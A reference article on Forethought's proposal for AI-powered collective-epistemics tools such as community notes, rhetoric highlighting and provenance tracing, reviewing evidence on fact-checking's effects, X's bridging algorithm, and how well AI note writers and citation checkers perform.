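# Forethought's design sketch of AI tools for collective epistemics

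## The proposal and its argument that tools can make honesty pay

Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2025), subtitled *Collective Epistemics*, is an article by Owen Cotton-Barratt, Lizka Vaintrob and Oly Sourbut. Collective epistemics is how a society shares and checks information and works out what to trust. The article describes five tools to help with this that near-term AI could power. It argues more broadly that widespread use of the tools could make honesty advantageous, and that a more honest society would have a better chance of coping with advanced AI.

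Forethought is a research nonprofit in Oxford funded by private donors. According to its *About us* page, it studies the transition to a world with superintelligent AI, meaning AI much more capable than people.

The article is dated 25 December 2025 on Forethought's website. On 5 February 2026 Forethought published an introduction to the series, *Design sketches for a more sensible world* (2026), and a day later the three authors announced the article on the Effective Altruism Forum in *Some tools for collective epistemics* (2026). The rest of the series covers assistants that help individuals make decisions, tools for forecasting and planning, software that helps groups negotiate, and ways to verify agreements without exposing private information.

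Lukas Finnveden had made much of the case earlier, also on Forethought's website. *Project ideas* (January 2024) lists possible work on how AI affects what people believe. A longer essay, *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (August 2024), distinguishes making AI better at finding out what is true from helping AI-discovered information spread and earn the right amount of trust. One of its suggestions for the second is an independent organisation that evaluates how truthful popular AI systems are, which is close to one of the five tools. Finnveden also argued for starting early, because people may accept a new method of settling questions more readily before they find out that it contradicts their views.

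### The five tools and what they run on

- Community notes for everything: short sourced comments on misleading content anywhere online, shown once raters who usually disagree find them helpful. The social network X already has these for posts.
- Rhetoric highlighting: automatic marking of sentences that are persuasive but misleading, or that misrepresent a cited source.
- Reliability tracking: scores for public speakers and organisations, based on how their past claims, predictions and promises turned out.
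- Epistemic virtue evals: tests of whether an AI model is calibrated (things it calls 70% likely happen about 70% of the time), clear, precise, unbiased, and free of flattery and manipulation.
- Provenance tracing: following a claim back through its citations to the data or judgement it rests on.

Four of these would use language models to do the checking, and the evals would test the models themselves. A language model is a program that developers train on a very large body of writing to predict text, and then train further to follow instructions. With access to a search engine, it can read a claim, look for sources, compare them with the claim and write a comment, and it can do this for far more posts than people could.

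Companies charge for this work by the token, a unit of text equal to about three quarters of an English word. They usually charge more for text the model writes, including any reasoning before its answer, than for text it reads. Forethought's estimates imply that high-quality models cost roughly $10 to $100 per million written tokens in late 2025. At those prices, a check that takes 1,000 written tokens costs between one and ten cents. Ten cents is a lot for every reader to pay for every post, but almost nothing when ten thousand readers share the same result, so checks are much more affordable for widely read material than for private reading.

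### Two equilibria

Cotton-Barratt, Vaintrob and Sourbut expect most of the benefit to come from changing what speakers find worth saying, rather than from helping individual readers. Suppose a minister is about to use a misleading figure in a speech. A good checking tool would keep the few listeners who have it from being misled. But if the minister knows that the figure will be publicly corrected within minutes, the minister may leave it out, which benefits everyone who hears the speech, including people who have never used the tool.

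Forethought explains this with two equilibria, states in which nobody gains by changing their behaviour alone. In a high-honesty equilibrium, most public statements are honest, at least from people who speak under their own names. Others disapprove of lying and find suspicious claims worth investigating, so being honest generally serves people best. In a low-honesty equilibrium, people lie a lot and nobody finds it remarkable. Liars face no serious penalty, which gives others a reason to lie too, and most people end up with a distorted picture of the world.

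The article compares this with corruption but does not develop the comparison. The usual argument is that an official who takes bribes stands out and risks a career when few others do it, but when nearly all do, an honest official gives up the money and gets little in return. Two countries with the same laws and similar people could therefore have very different levels of corruption for a long time.

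This reference uses a simple calculation with invented numbers to illustrate what better detection can and cannot do; Forethought offers no such model. Suppose a lie gains the speaker 9 points. Others catch it with probability p, and a speaker they catch loses 60h points, where h is the share of speakers who are honest. The penalty grows with h because honest people are the ones who treat a lie as a scandal. Honesty is then the better choice when the expected penalty, 60 × p × h, is greater than 9, or equivalently when h is greater than 0.15/p.

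At p = 0.2, honesty is the better strategy only if more than 75% of speakers are already honest. Raising p to 0.3 lowers that tipping point to 50%. In a society where 60% are honest, the weaker detection means a liar loses 7.2 points on average and gains 9, so more people start lying, which shrinks the penalty further. With the stronger detection, the average loss rises to 10.8 and the society moves towards honesty. A society at 40% keeps moving towards lying in both cases, because it is below both tipping points. Below 15%, even perfect detection would not help, because too few people would be left who mind being lied to.

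The result depends heavily on how the penalty and the gain change with h. If the penalty were the same at every h, there would be no tipping point, only a level of detection above which lying stops being worthwhile. The gain probably isn't fixed either. Lies work better on trusting listeners, so a liar may have more to gain in an honest society. If the gain were 12h instead of 9, h would cancel out and honesty would be the better choice whenever p was above 0.2, however dishonest the society was at the start. That version is more favorable to the proposal, because a good enough tool could make any society with at least some honest speakers more honest. Forethought does not say which version is closer to the truth.

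Forethought argues that the timing is good. When technology changes how people interact, it is unusually uncertain for a while which equilibrium a society will settle into, especially if the technology changes how hard it is to monitor honesty. In the illustration, that means a change in p. The article considers two periods: the near term, when people use AI to navigate information much like today's, and a later one in which AI systems produce most of the written record and other AI systems read it on people's behalf.

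Forethought gives three reasons why a high-honesty society would face less existential risk (the risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's prospects). Unscrupulous actors would find it harder to gain power by manipulating what others believe. Society could more easily see which actions risk a catastrophe and correct the incentives behind them. A healthy information environment also seems good for facing new problems generally, even if nobody can list in advance all the ways it would help.

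The second reason has the most support, while the third is closer to a hunch than an argument. Finnveden argued in the August 2024 essay that most of the risk of an AI takeover comes from "unforced errors", since hardly anyone powerful wants a takeover but many underestimate the danger. Finnveden's estimate of the probability of a takeover would more than halve if people held reasonable, well-calibrated beliefs about the risk. This is one person's estimate, but it explains why people worried about AI would spend time on fact-checking software.

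### Whether the threat of exposure changes what politicians say

The argument depends on speakers responding to the risk of exposure. Politicians are a good group to test this on, because they have a lot to gain from misleading people and fact-checkers already watch them.

Nyhan and Reifler (2014) reported the first field experiment on the question in *The Effect of Fact-checking on Elites*. The *American Journal of Political Science* published the final version the next year (Nyhan and Reifler, 2015). Before the November 2012 election, they randomly divided 1,169 US state legislators into three groups. The legislators came from nine states with a local affiliate of PolitiFact, an organisation that rates politicians' statements from "True" to "Pants on Fire". One group received three letters between August and October, containing a reminder that PolitiFact was active in the state, a description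 of how a bad rating can damage a reputation or an election campaign, and two sample "Pants on Fire" verdicts. A second group received letters about a study of politicians' accuracy that did not mention fact-checking. The third received nothing.

By election day, PolitiFact or a news article had questioned the accuracy of statements by 5 of the legislators who were sent warning letters (1.3%) and 22 of those in the other two groups combined (2.8%). The warned legislators did not get less press coverage, so the letters do not seem to have simply made them say less.

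That is a fall of more than half, but it rests on 27 people. Using a one-sided test, which counts only differences in the expected direction, Nyhan and Reifler calculated a 2.8% chance of a gap this large if the letters did nothing. A two-sided test would roughly double that to 5.6%, just over the usual 5% limit. The difference in PolitiFact ratings alone, 4 legislators against 14, could well be luck. The study also counted public criticism rather than lies, so a legislator who swapped specific claims for vague ones would have looked like a success. Nyhan and Reifler credit a reviewer with raising this possibility and leave it to later research.

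Later research found exactly that. For *Fact-Checking Politicians* (2026), Mattozzi, Nocito and Sobbrio worked with Pagella Politica, Italy's leading fact-checking organisation, and used real fact-checks instead of warning letters. They followed 55 mid-ranking members of parliament for 16 weeks in 2021 and collected all their statements from the main news agencies. In each of ten weeks, they randomly picked one politician who had said something incorrect the week before. Pagella Politica then published a check of one of the incorrect statements and tagged the politician on Twitter. Online adverts aimed at the area around parliament publicised the checks to the other politicians, so that the experiment would measure the effect of being targeted and not just of learning that fact-checkers exist.

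The ten targets averaged 0.67 incorrect statements a week before the experiment. After a fact-check, that number fell by 0.38 relative to the other politicians, and the effect lasted up to eight weeks. Part of the fall would probably have happened anyway, because someone chosen just after a bad week is likely to do better the next. To allow for this, Mattozzi and colleagues compared the targets with others who had also just made an incorrect statement, and the fall shrank to 0.27. Ten is a small sample, but the pattern also held in a pilot study and an observational sample, which brought the total to 20 fact-checked politicians out of 86.

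However, the fact-checked politicians did not make more correct statements. They made about 6.5 fewer statements a week, from an average of 52, though this result is statistically weaker, and a larger share of their statements was impossible to verify. This complicates the equilibrium argument, because speakers in the illustration can only lie or tell the truth, while real ones can also say something that nobody can check. Mattozzi and colleagues think replacing false statements with vague ones may still be worthwhile if the vague ones persuade voters less. They also point out that voters need checkable statements to hold anyone to account.

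The Italian study is also a better test of whether honesty spreads from one speaker to the next, as the equilibrium argument requires. Politicians who shared a party or parliamentary committee with a fact-checked politician did not change their behaviour. This result is not conclusive, because the adverts reached everybody and the design could not detect a response that all 55 politicians shared. Still, the experiment shows only that a fact-check deters its target.

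One result is more encouraging for a tool like reliability tracking. Politicians who had received a negative fact-check in the previous year reacted more strongly to a new one than those who hadn't, by 0.36 of a standard deviation against 0.22. Mattozzi and colleagues favour the explanation that each further exposure hurts more than the last, perhaps because voters or party leaders lose patience. If so, a lasting public record could deter more than scattered corrections do. *The Reputational Penalty* (Ausubel, Davies and Porter, 2025) also offers some direct evidence that audiences penalise politicians for spreading misinformation. Across three studies, fact-checks on abortion, a very polarised subject, worsened people's attitudes towards the politicians responsible. But according to Mattozzi and colleagues, the wider literature on how fact-checks affect citizens' beliefs and their views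 of politicians is mixed.

Both field experiments took place where fact-checking existed but was rare. Only 26 of the US legislators received any PolitiFact rating during the study. Forethought proposes checking nearly everything, and it's hard to know whether a correction would still hurt if every public figure had hundreds of them. Nyhan and Reifler raise the possibility that it wouldn't, though they expect politicians to become more careful as fact-checking spreads.

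### The risks that Forethought postponed

The 2025 article acknowledges in its introduction that AI could also make matters much worse, but leaves that subject for later. Forethought's *The good, the bad and the ugly* discussed it in April 2026.

Some of the harms in that essay could happen without anyone intending them. AI may speed up technological change until even good tools can't keep people informed. It can produce large amounts of plausible but wrong text, and fake images and recordings that are hard to tell from real evidence. People may lose the habit of thinking for themselves, or retreat into information bubbles filtered by an AI system. The tools are also a risk, because an early, mediocre one could win people's trust and keep better ones out.

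Other harms are deliberate. Governments and companies could use AI to produce personalised propaganda, train subtly biased models that millions of people consult, watch private communications and punish dissent, or sabotage the tools that would expose them. In the illustration above, convincing fake evidence lowers p. If p fell from 0.3 to 0.2, the society with 60% honest speakers would get worse instead of improving.

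Forethought thinks collective epistemics could get better or worse, mainly because the process is self-reinforcing. People with good information and reasoning tools are better at recognising which new tools are good, and people with bad ones are worse at it. AI adds another feedback loop, since what models write today becomes training data for later models. Historically, such spirals were limited because it took a lot of human effort to keep pushing in one direction, and because institutions had time to adapt. AI greatly reduces the effort and may bring change faster than institutions can adapt. Forethought adds in a footnote that runaway decline may be likelier than runaway improvement. It also expects the kind of evasion measured in the Italian experiment, with politicians turning to subtler language once readers use rhetoric highlighting. It still expects a strongly positive net effect,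 because provenance is hard to fake and removing the cruder rhetoric is already a large improvement.

A reader's comment under the essay suggests that most of the task may be getting people to want accuracy in the first place, since people who feel threatened tend to say and believe whatever holds their own side together. How much people want accuracy affects the size of the penalty for lying, which a better detector does not raise by itself. Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics*, from the same month, similarly argues that building these tools will eventually stop being the hard part, because as AI takes over more research and development, anyone willing to spend enough on computing will be able to build strong versions quickly.

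*AI Epistemic Risks*, a June 2026 review of the evidence by 30 researchers (Yang, Casper and colleagues), reaches much the same verdict. It names manipulation, people handing their thinking over to machines, and feedback loops as the main dangers, and concludes that AI could improve collective reasoning more than any earlier technology but will not do so by default.

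## Community notes for everything

X already runs a version of this tool and publishes the data, so researchers have measured quite a lot about it. Forethought's broader version would work on any web page. Next to a questionable claim, readers would see a small card with brief context, a link to a longer report with sources, and a button for rating the card. Forethought's mock-up shows an article about data centres and a water crisis, with a card explaining that farming, not data centres, contaminated the water.

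AI systems would write the cards. AI classifiers would predict whether a large consensus of readers would find each card helpful, and cards that passed could appear straight away. The prediction would vary by site, because sites have different readers. People's ratings would then confirm or overrule the prediction. Showing cards before people have rated them is the biggest difference from X, where a note stays hidden from ordinary users until human raters approve it.

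### How the bridging algorithm works

X's volunteers both write notes and rate them as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). If a simple majority decided, the larger political side could push through whatever it liked. X instead uses a bridging algorithm, a scoring method that favours notes that people with differing viewpoints find helpful. It fits this model to everyone's past ratings:

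predicted rating = overall mean + rater intercept + note intercept + (rater factor × note factor)

The rater intercept is how generous a rater generally is. The rater factor is the rater's viewpoint, estimated from past ratings alone. Li and Bakker explain in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026) that in practice it closely matches political ideology, with negative values on the left and positive ones on the right. The note factor is how much more a note appeals to one end of that scale than the other. The note intercept is the approval that these three terms don't explain. If it is above X's threshold, the note gets helpful status (officially "Currently Rated Helpful") and all users can see it.

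In an example with invented numbers, the overall mean is 0.3, the threshold is 0.4, every rater intercept is zero, and left-leaning raters sit at −1 and right-leaning ones at +1. Ninety right-leaning raters all find a polarising note helpful, and ten left-leaning raters all find it unhelpful. To fit these ratings, 0.3 + intercept + factor must equal 1, and 0.3 + intercept − factor must equal 0. This gives a note factor of 0.5 and a note intercept of 0.2, which is below the threshold, so the note stays hidden despite 90% approval. If 80% of each side finds a second note helpful and the rest find it unhelpful, its factor is 0 and its intercept is 0.5, so it appears despite its lower overall approval.

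The real model also includes a penalty that pulls every note's intercept towards zero, with less effect as the note gets more ratings. If the penalty weighs as much as five ratings (again an invented number), the bridging note's intercept is 0.5 × n/(n + 5) after n ratings. That is 0.33 after 10 ratings and 0.45 after 50, so with the same level of approval, the note is hidden after 10 ratings but visible after 50.

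The formula has no term for accuracy. The hope is that people who usually disagree will rarely agree on something false, and some evidence supports this. X's own Community Notes team cites a study that found 97% of a sample of notes on COVID-19 vaccines entirely accurate (Miller, Baxter et al., 2026, *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*).

Forethought also cites two studies of what happens after a note appears. In one, reposts fell by 46%. In the other, misleading posts spread 62% less on average, and the odds that the author deleted the post rose by 103%. The probability of deletion rises by less than the odds do: if 10% of authors would have deleted their posts anyway, about 18% would do so with a note. The deletion result comes closest to supporting the equilibrium argument, because the speakers themselves retract what they said.

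The effect on the platform as a whole is much smaller. The published version of the second study found that notes reduced later spread by 61.2% but total engagement by only 14.9%, according to EconoTimes' *X Accounted for 55% of Tracked Midterm False-Claim Appearances, NewsGuard Says* (2026). The effect was also weaker for political posts and prominent accounts. Delay probably explains much of the gap between the two figures. *The trust consensus paradox*, by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which studies disinformation, reports a median delay of more than 15 hours between a misleading post and a helpful note, while most views come in the first few hours.

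### How AI note writers compare with people

In September 2025, X admitted the first AI note writer, an automated account that proposes notes for human raters to judge as they would any others. *X Is Using AI Fact-Checkers* (2025), an article in the Columbia Journalism Review, reported that eight such accounts wrote 5% to 10% of each day's visible notes that autumn. In the first three weeks of May 2026, eight AI contributors wrote 50.3% of visible notes, according to Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception. Miller and colleagues report that the daily number of notes reaching helpful status, from people and AI together, rose by 86% in the year to September 2026.

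The comparison most favourable to AI comes from *AI Writers on Community Notes*, an analysis by the US think tank R Street of 423,915 notes from September 2025 to March 2026. It found that 18.0% of AI notes reached helpful status, compared with 8.9% of human notes. Among notes that received a verdict of helpful or not helpful, 88.8% of AI notes and 68.5% of human notes were rated helpful.

Li and Bakker, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, at first got the opposite result. They ran an AI note writer for three months from November 2025. One model searched the web and X for evidence, and another decided whether the post needed a note and wrote it. The system published 1,614 notes on 1,597 posts. Li and Bakker compared these with 1,332 human notes on the same posts, using 108,169 ratings from 42,521 people. They found that 13.07% of the AI notes reached helpful status, compared with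 18.02% of the human notes.

Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of posts. R Street counted human notes on any post, including obscure ones that few people would rate. Li and Bakker counted human notes only on posts that their own system had also covered. X passes a post to AI note writers only after enough users flag it as misleading, and human notes do much better on such posts. The AI notes had no such advantage in this comparison. They were counted on the 814 posts that also had human notes and on 783 that didn't, and those 783 may have attracted less attention.

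The wait for flags also made the AI notes late. On the 814 shared posts, 66% of the human notes came first, which gave them more time and better placement to collect ratings. Across the whole sample, the median human note got 51 ratings and the median AI note got 22. The bridging algorithm's penalty then lowered the scores of notes with fewer ratings.

Li and Bakker dealt with this in two ways. They first looked at individual ratings instead of final outcomes. On a scale from 0 to 1, politically neutral raters scored AI notes about 0.10 higher than human notes, and left-leaning raters did nearly the same, but right-leaning raters scored them only about 0.01 higher. That is a weakness in a system that needs agreement from both sides. Li and Bakker then recalculated the scores using only people who had rated every note on a post. The AI notes averaged 0.21 and the human notes 0.18, though the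 difference in how many reached helpful status could be due to chance.

The AI notes were therefore somewhat better than typical human notes on the same posts. R Street's twofold gap probably arose largely because people and AI write about different posts. When the same person rated an AI note and a human note on the same post, they gave both the same rating 71% of the time.

Both studies found that raters who were not fully satisfied marked AI notes "not needed" more often than human notes. In Li and Bakker's comparison of shared posts, the rates were 36.6% for AI notes and 25.7% for human notes. R Street describes one AI note that correctly identified where a meme character came from, but the post was just a joke, and a tool that covered the whole internet would encounter many of those.

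### Predicting what raters will think

X's Community Writer is the closest system so far to Forethought's classifiers. One model predicts which posts are likely to end up with a helpful note. Two versions of Grok, X's language model, draft notes, and other models reject weak drafts. Another model tracks early ratings and deletes notes that look likely to fail. Miller and colleagues report that in June 2026 the system wrote 41% of all proposed notes and 52% of those that reached helpful status.

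However, X uses these predictions only to hold notes back. Human raters still decide what appears, so the system's success is weak evidence of how early release would go. That June the system produced about 240,000 drafts and submitted about 40,000 of them, and roughly 3,600 reached helpful status. The others weren't necessarily bad, since many notes never get enough ratings. But if X had shown every note that passed the filters, users would have seen about eleven times as many notes, and most would have lacked cross-party agreement.

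In October 2025, an AI note writer proposed a note saying that a news clip of a large protest in Boston was from 2017. The clip was recent and raters never approved the note, but screenshots of the note spread and Senator Ted Cruz repeated the claim in a tweet that has since been deleted, as CJR reported. With early release, the false note could have appeared under the clip itself.

The reason to take some of that risk is speed. R Street found that the median AI note waited 6.0 hours for a verdict, about as long as a human note, so writing notes faster does not by itself remove most of the delay. A sensible first trial might cover only the topics where the predictions are most reliable. Li and Bakker's AI notes did best on health and conspiracy theories, and had little or no advantage on posts about AI-generated content.

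### Why most notes never appear

AI can write far more notes than volunteers can rate. In *Briefing*, an October article, DiResta, Mantzarlis and Silverman (2026) report that 88% of notes are stuck waiting for more ratings. R Street counted 304 ratings for every AI note that became visible and 908 for every human one. It estimates that the number of AI notes that appear would roughly double if the waiting ones got enough ratings. This assumes the waiting notes would do as well as those already rated, which seems optimistic if raters look at the most promising posts first.

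The same shortage of raters has held back collaborative notes, which X introduced in February 2026. Grok drafts these notes and revises them using raters' suggestions. De, Slaughter and colleagues (2026) studied 19,146 versions of them on 10,600 posts in *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes*. The revisions helped, but only 1.8% of the notes reached helpful status, compared with 14.1% of ordinary AI notes and 9.0% of human ones. A note effectively needs ten ratings to become visible, and the median collaborative note had five raters. Still, about three quarters of the posts had no other note, so the few that succeeded mostly added coverage.

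More raters would not solve every problem with community notes. DiResta's *Why X's Community Notes is Struggling to Factcheck the LA Mayoral Election* describes how a rumour spread during the 2026 election that the candidate Spencer Pratt had received none of a batch of 24,000 votes. Contributors wrote about fifty notes to correct it, but none appeared, because raters could not agree on facts that anyone could check. The bridging algorithm cannot distinguish a partisan note from an accurate one that a single party rejects.

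DiResta later built an AI note writer for the midterm elections, and *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* (2026) describes another problem. State and local government websites often block automated programs, so the bot couldn't use what election officials had said until a journalist or fact-checker republished it.

NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, said in October 2026 that X's notes had failed to flag 93.1% of a sample of posts with false claims about the US midterms. The Straits Times' *X Community Notes 'failed' to flag US election falsehoods, study says* (2026) describes the figure as a share of claims, but IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's X 'Failed' to Flag 93% of False US Midterm Claims* (2026) makes clear that it is a share of posts. Thirteen posts had notes, which implies a sample of about 188. NewsGuard's separate election tracker listed only 27 different false claims,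 so many of the posts probably repeated the same claims. It's unclear how NewsGuard chose the posts, but its result is similar to that of the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which found visible notes on 10% of popular false claims in a sample about two hurricanes in 2024.

X itself runs the six dominant AI accounts, according to the October article by DiResta and colleagues, and in September those accounts produced more than 90% of AI notes and 55% of all visible notes. The article corrected Indicator, which in May 2026 had described the people behind the leading AI accounts as a small group of hobbyists and researchers. X has published its system's code, and Miller and colleagues say the system works under the same rules as everyone else's. But X can use its own models and data for free, while outsiders have to pay. Community Notes was meant to take decisions about misinformation away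 from the company. Raters can still veto notes from X's accounts, but the company now chooses most of the notes they get to approve.

### What a visible note costs

Forethought's estimate of one to ten cents per check assumes 1,000 written tokens, which is a very rough guess. X's system does more work than that, since it can draft six versions of a note and then take five samples from each of two checking models. If each of those 16 steps takes 1,000 tokens, a post costs $0.16 to $1.60 at Forethought's late-2025 prices. X also made about 66 drafts for each note that reached helpful status, so each visible note would cost about $11 to $106. These figures exclude charges for web searches and for the text and images the models read.

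Even the highest figure is only about a cent per reader for a post with ten thousand readers. The volunteers' time may well be worth more. R Street assumes each rating takes a minute and a half, so 304 ratings take 7.6 hours, worth $114 at its assumed rate of $15 an hour. Cheaper models would not reduce the cost of the volunteers' time.

### Getting notes beyond X

Forethought expects adoption to be harder than the technology. The first commenter under the forum post by Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, mako yass, agreed, writing that browser extensions almost never become widely used and that developers have already built several tools for annotating any web page. Ad blockers are the exception, used by about 30% of internet users, but they appeal to nearly everyone and have had decades of publicity.

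Notes are also harder to start than ad blockers, which work for their first user, because a bridging algorithm needs a good number of raters with different views on the same page. One reply suggested starting with a single community, for example by annotating the top 20 posts on Hacker News, a technology forum, so that contributors could expect someone to see their notes. Another suggestion was to build the tool into AI assistants, beginning with a plugin for Anthropic's Claude. The original commenter doubted that an assistant could withstand constant attempts to manipulate it on the open web. An assistant could reach many people without requiring them to install anything new, but it would not provide the raters that the algorithm needs.

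Forethought's article suggests other ways around the problem. Social networks or browsers could build notes in, or developers could offer them to other products through a programming interface. Experts could use the tools on everyone else's behalf, much as weather satellites improve forecasts for people who never look at satellite data. The tools could also be a consumer product, which the article compares to antivirus software.

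So far, the platforms themselves have spread the idea. Meta, TikTok and YouTube have introduced something similar, and Meta ended its professional fact-checking programme in the United States in 2025. Mantzarlis (2026), in *Meta’s election Community Notes caught politicians*, collected 6,519 visible notes from Facebook, Instagram and Threads in the month before the midterms. About a quarter were about US politics, and some corrected politicians, whose posts Meta used to exempt from fact-checking. But many only added opinions or unnecessary context instead of checking facts. Meta says it publishes an average of 240 notes a day. On X, a much smaller platform, raters approved roughly 200 a day in the period R Street studied.

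In September 2026 Meta began testing notes in 16 Spanish-speaking countries in Latin America, as a step towards replacing its professional fact-checkers there too. Its Oversight Board, which Meta funds to review its moderation decisions, has said that notes are not an adequate replacement. If notes put professional fact-checkers out of work, AI note writers will also have less to cite. R Street found that these AI writers often cite Reuters, the BBC and fact-checkers such as Snopes and PolitiFact.

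## Checking a text: rhetoric highlighting and provenance tracing

Community notes mostly deal with posts bad enough for people to report. Much misleading writing is milder. For example, a writer presents a tentative finding as proof, or leaves out an important part of a quotation. Forethought proposes one tool that would mark such passages as people read or write, and another that would trace any claim back to its source.

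### From a sentence to a highlight

The rhetoric highlighter would look for fallacies, loaded language, insinuation, selective quotation, buried assumptions, misused statistics and citations that don't support the text. It would underline minor problems faintly and use colours for different kinds of manipulation. Readers could hover over a mark for a one-line explanation, click for the evidence, or switch off whole categories.

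Suppose a newspaper column contains this invented sentence: "A landmark study proves that banning phones in schools raises exam results, so every month of delay robs children of their future." In the (also invented) study, results rose slightly among the weakest quarter of pupils and stayed the same for everyone else, and the researchers warned that something other than the ban might explain the rise. Forethought's design would handle the sentence in five steps:

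1. Split the text into explicit and implied claims. The explicit claim is that a study proves bans raise results. The sentence also implies that this holds for pupils in general and that waiting does serious harm.
2. Fetch the cited passages. The system finds the study and pulls out the result for the weakest pupils and the researchers' warning.
3. Classify the problems. "Proves" overstates the evidence, "raises exam results" stretches a finding about a quarter of pupils to all of them, and "robs children of their future" is loaded language.
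4. Judge how much each one matters. The column's argument rests on the study, so misrepresenting it is serious. The loaded phrase is minor, since most readers can see it for what it is.
5. Choose what to show. The reader gets one highlight, with the note "The study found a small rise among the weakest quarter of pupils and could not tell whether the ban caused it." If the column already has three marks for loaded language, the system leaves out a fourth.

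The writer's version would run the same checks on a draft, like a spellchecker, so the columnist could fix the sentence before it misled anyone. It may also be easier to sell, because writers have a reason to fear a public correction, while readers may not want marks on a column they agree with. Forethought lists a plugin for authors among its possible first products, along with a "does the paper actually say that?" button and marked-up versions of articles from major news outlets.

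### What an hour of reading costs

Forethought assumes that a page has 20 sentences and takes two minutes to read, so a person gets through 600 sentences an hour. It allows five calls to a language model per sentence and 1,000 tokens per call, which it considers probably excessive:

600 sentences × 5 calls × 1,000 tokens = 3 million tokens an hour

At $10 per million tokens, checking an hour's reading costs $30. Forethought's estimates range from about $1 to hundreds of dollars, depending on the model. Few people would pay $30 to check an hour of newspaper reading, but a single page takes only 100,000 tokens, or $1, and if 10,000 readers share the result, it costs each of them a hundredth of a cent. A dollar a page is also cheap for a writer, who needs the check only once or twice per article.

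Checking has become cheaper than this, at least for citations. *Understanding before verifying* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that costs about 1.2 cents per citation, mostly for reading the full text of the cited paper. Even if all 600 sentences needed such a check, the hour would cost about $7, and most sentences in a newspaper cite nothing. But the figure doesn't cover the search for other kinds of rhetoric.

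Expensive models may not be necessary either. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (Leung, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) tested how well eight models judge whether a source supports a claim. Claude Opus 4.6 cost about 23 times as much per decision as GPT-5-mini, but the differences between the eight models' scores on this task were small enough to be due to chance.

### How well AI checks a citation

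Leung and colleagues planted errors in a long report on 25 subjects. One was the claim that a Taylor series is a finite sum, with a link to a textbook that says it is infinite. None of the eight judges did very well, with F1 scores for factual support ranging from 0.65 to 0.75. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if a system finds most of what it should and raises few false alarms.

He and colleagues instead used 1,444 real citations from information science that experts had labelled as accurate, a minor error or a major error. Overstating a finding, as the columnist did, can count as a minor error. The best automated version scored 0.69 on the 144 citations held back for testing. Much of the difficulty was in Forethought's second step, finding the right passage, because a citing sentence often mixes the source's finding with the writer's own additions. The system found better passages when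 it first rewrote the sentence to keep only what the source should support. But even when people supplied the passages and rewritten claims, the best score was 0.75.

Results were even worse in *Peerify* (2026), which tested whether AI can check peer reviewers' claims about a paper against the paper itself. The best scores were about 0.45 to 0.50. He and colleagues recommend using their system for screening and leaving the final decision to experts, which seems right for all of these tools. A "does the paper actually say that?" button that shows the passage next to the claim would be useful even if its verdicts were mediocre, because the reader could compare the two.

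### How well AI finds misleading rhetoric

Rhetoric is harder to check than a citation because there may be no source to compare it with. The most informative test is in *BAIT* (Fettach and De Bie, 2026). Two trained annotators read 50 news articles and marked passages that exploit any of nine mental shortcuts, such as trusting a claim because an expert made it or because the article keeps repeating it. Six leading models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6, then tried to do the same.

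Given ten worked examples, the best model scored 0.69 at naming which of the nine an article contained, close to the 0.75 that the two annotators scored against each other. A highlighter has to mark the passages responsible, and at that task the best model scored 0.22 and the annotators 0.50.

The models tended to flag too much. They found "authority bias" in 30 articles on average when the agreed answer was 19, and excessive negativity in 39 instead of 23. In one article with nothing to find, all six flagged a plain report of a death toll and a sentence that only attributed a fact to a public health agency. Fettach and De Bie conclude that the models respond to surface cues, such as a named expert or a grim word, rather than to whether the expert's name is used in place of evidence. The models had only one-line definitions while the annotators had a full codebook, so better instructions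 might help. But a tool that made these mistakes would give readers false warnings about sound reporting.

*A Browser-based Open Source Assistant for Multimodal Content Verification* (2026) describes a working prototype that looks a lot like Forethought's sketch. It highlights sentences that use any of 23 persuasion techniques and names the technique when the user hovers. A slider sets how confident the system must be before it highlights a sentence. Its average score across techniques is only 0.24. An earlier browser extension, *Iffy-Or-Not* (2025), highlights fallacies and suggests questions to ask about them. In a study with 18 users, it made people more attentive to the text, but some disliked it because it interfered with their reason for reading.

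### Whether highlights change what readers think

Most experiments have tested whether highlights teach people to spot slanted language later on their own. *Visual Indicators to Increase the Detection of Linguistic Media Bias* (Hinterreiter et al., 2026) tested this with 214 Americans, who read short news statements with one of six kinds of bias indicator or none. They then marked biased words in new statements without indicators. Those who had seen highlights found 37% of the biased words, compared with 25% in the control group, and had slightly fewer false alarms. Agreement with a statement's politics had a larger effect than the highlights. Both liberals and conservatives were worse at spotting bias in statements that favored their own side.

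Experts had chosen those highlights. Spinde, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Media Literacy*, compared human labels with AI ones in an experiment with 470 people. Both helped, but the AI labels had about half the effect, and once the AI labels were gone, the remaining advantage over the control group could have been due to chance. The AI was a much older kind of model, so a current one might do better.

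Constant warnings might also make people distrust everything. *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* (Guo, Ye and colleagues, 2026) found no sign of this in an experiment with 749 Americans. Some participants, chosen at random, learned common persuasion strategies, with or without a reminder that persuasive language does not make a claim false. Every group believed true claims almost equally. Participants who got both the strategies and the reminder weren't significantly better overall at telling true claims from false ones than those who got no lesson, but they did better with claims they found unfamiliar.

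The language model Gemini 2.5 Flash was less robust. When Guo and colleagues gave it the strategies without the reminder, it judged true claims less credible and got worse at separating them from false ones. With the reminder, it did better than with no lesson. A highlighter should probably include the reminder too, both in its instructions to the model and in what it shows people.

No good test exists of rhetoric highlighting as Forethought proposes it. A good test would put AI-generated highlights on real articles and measure whether readers end up with more accurate beliefs about the subject, ideally over months, since people may learn to ignore the highlights.

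### Following a claim to its origin

Provenance tracing goes beyond the cited source to the source's own sources. For example, in 1980 the *New England Journal of Medicine* printed a letter by Porter and Jick. As He and colleagues note, others later cited it widely as evidence that opioids carried a low risk of addiction. Anyone who followed the citations back would have found a single paragraph about hospital patients.

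Forethought's system would first break documents into single claims and tag each one with its context, whether it is new or borrowed, and whether it is a factual claim or an opinion. It would then follow the citations, and the citations of those citations, to build a tree that ends in data or in somebody's judgement. Where a writer cites nothing, the system would infer a likely source. If a column includes an oddly specific figure that appeared in a press release two days earlier, the tree could include the press release with a probability attached.

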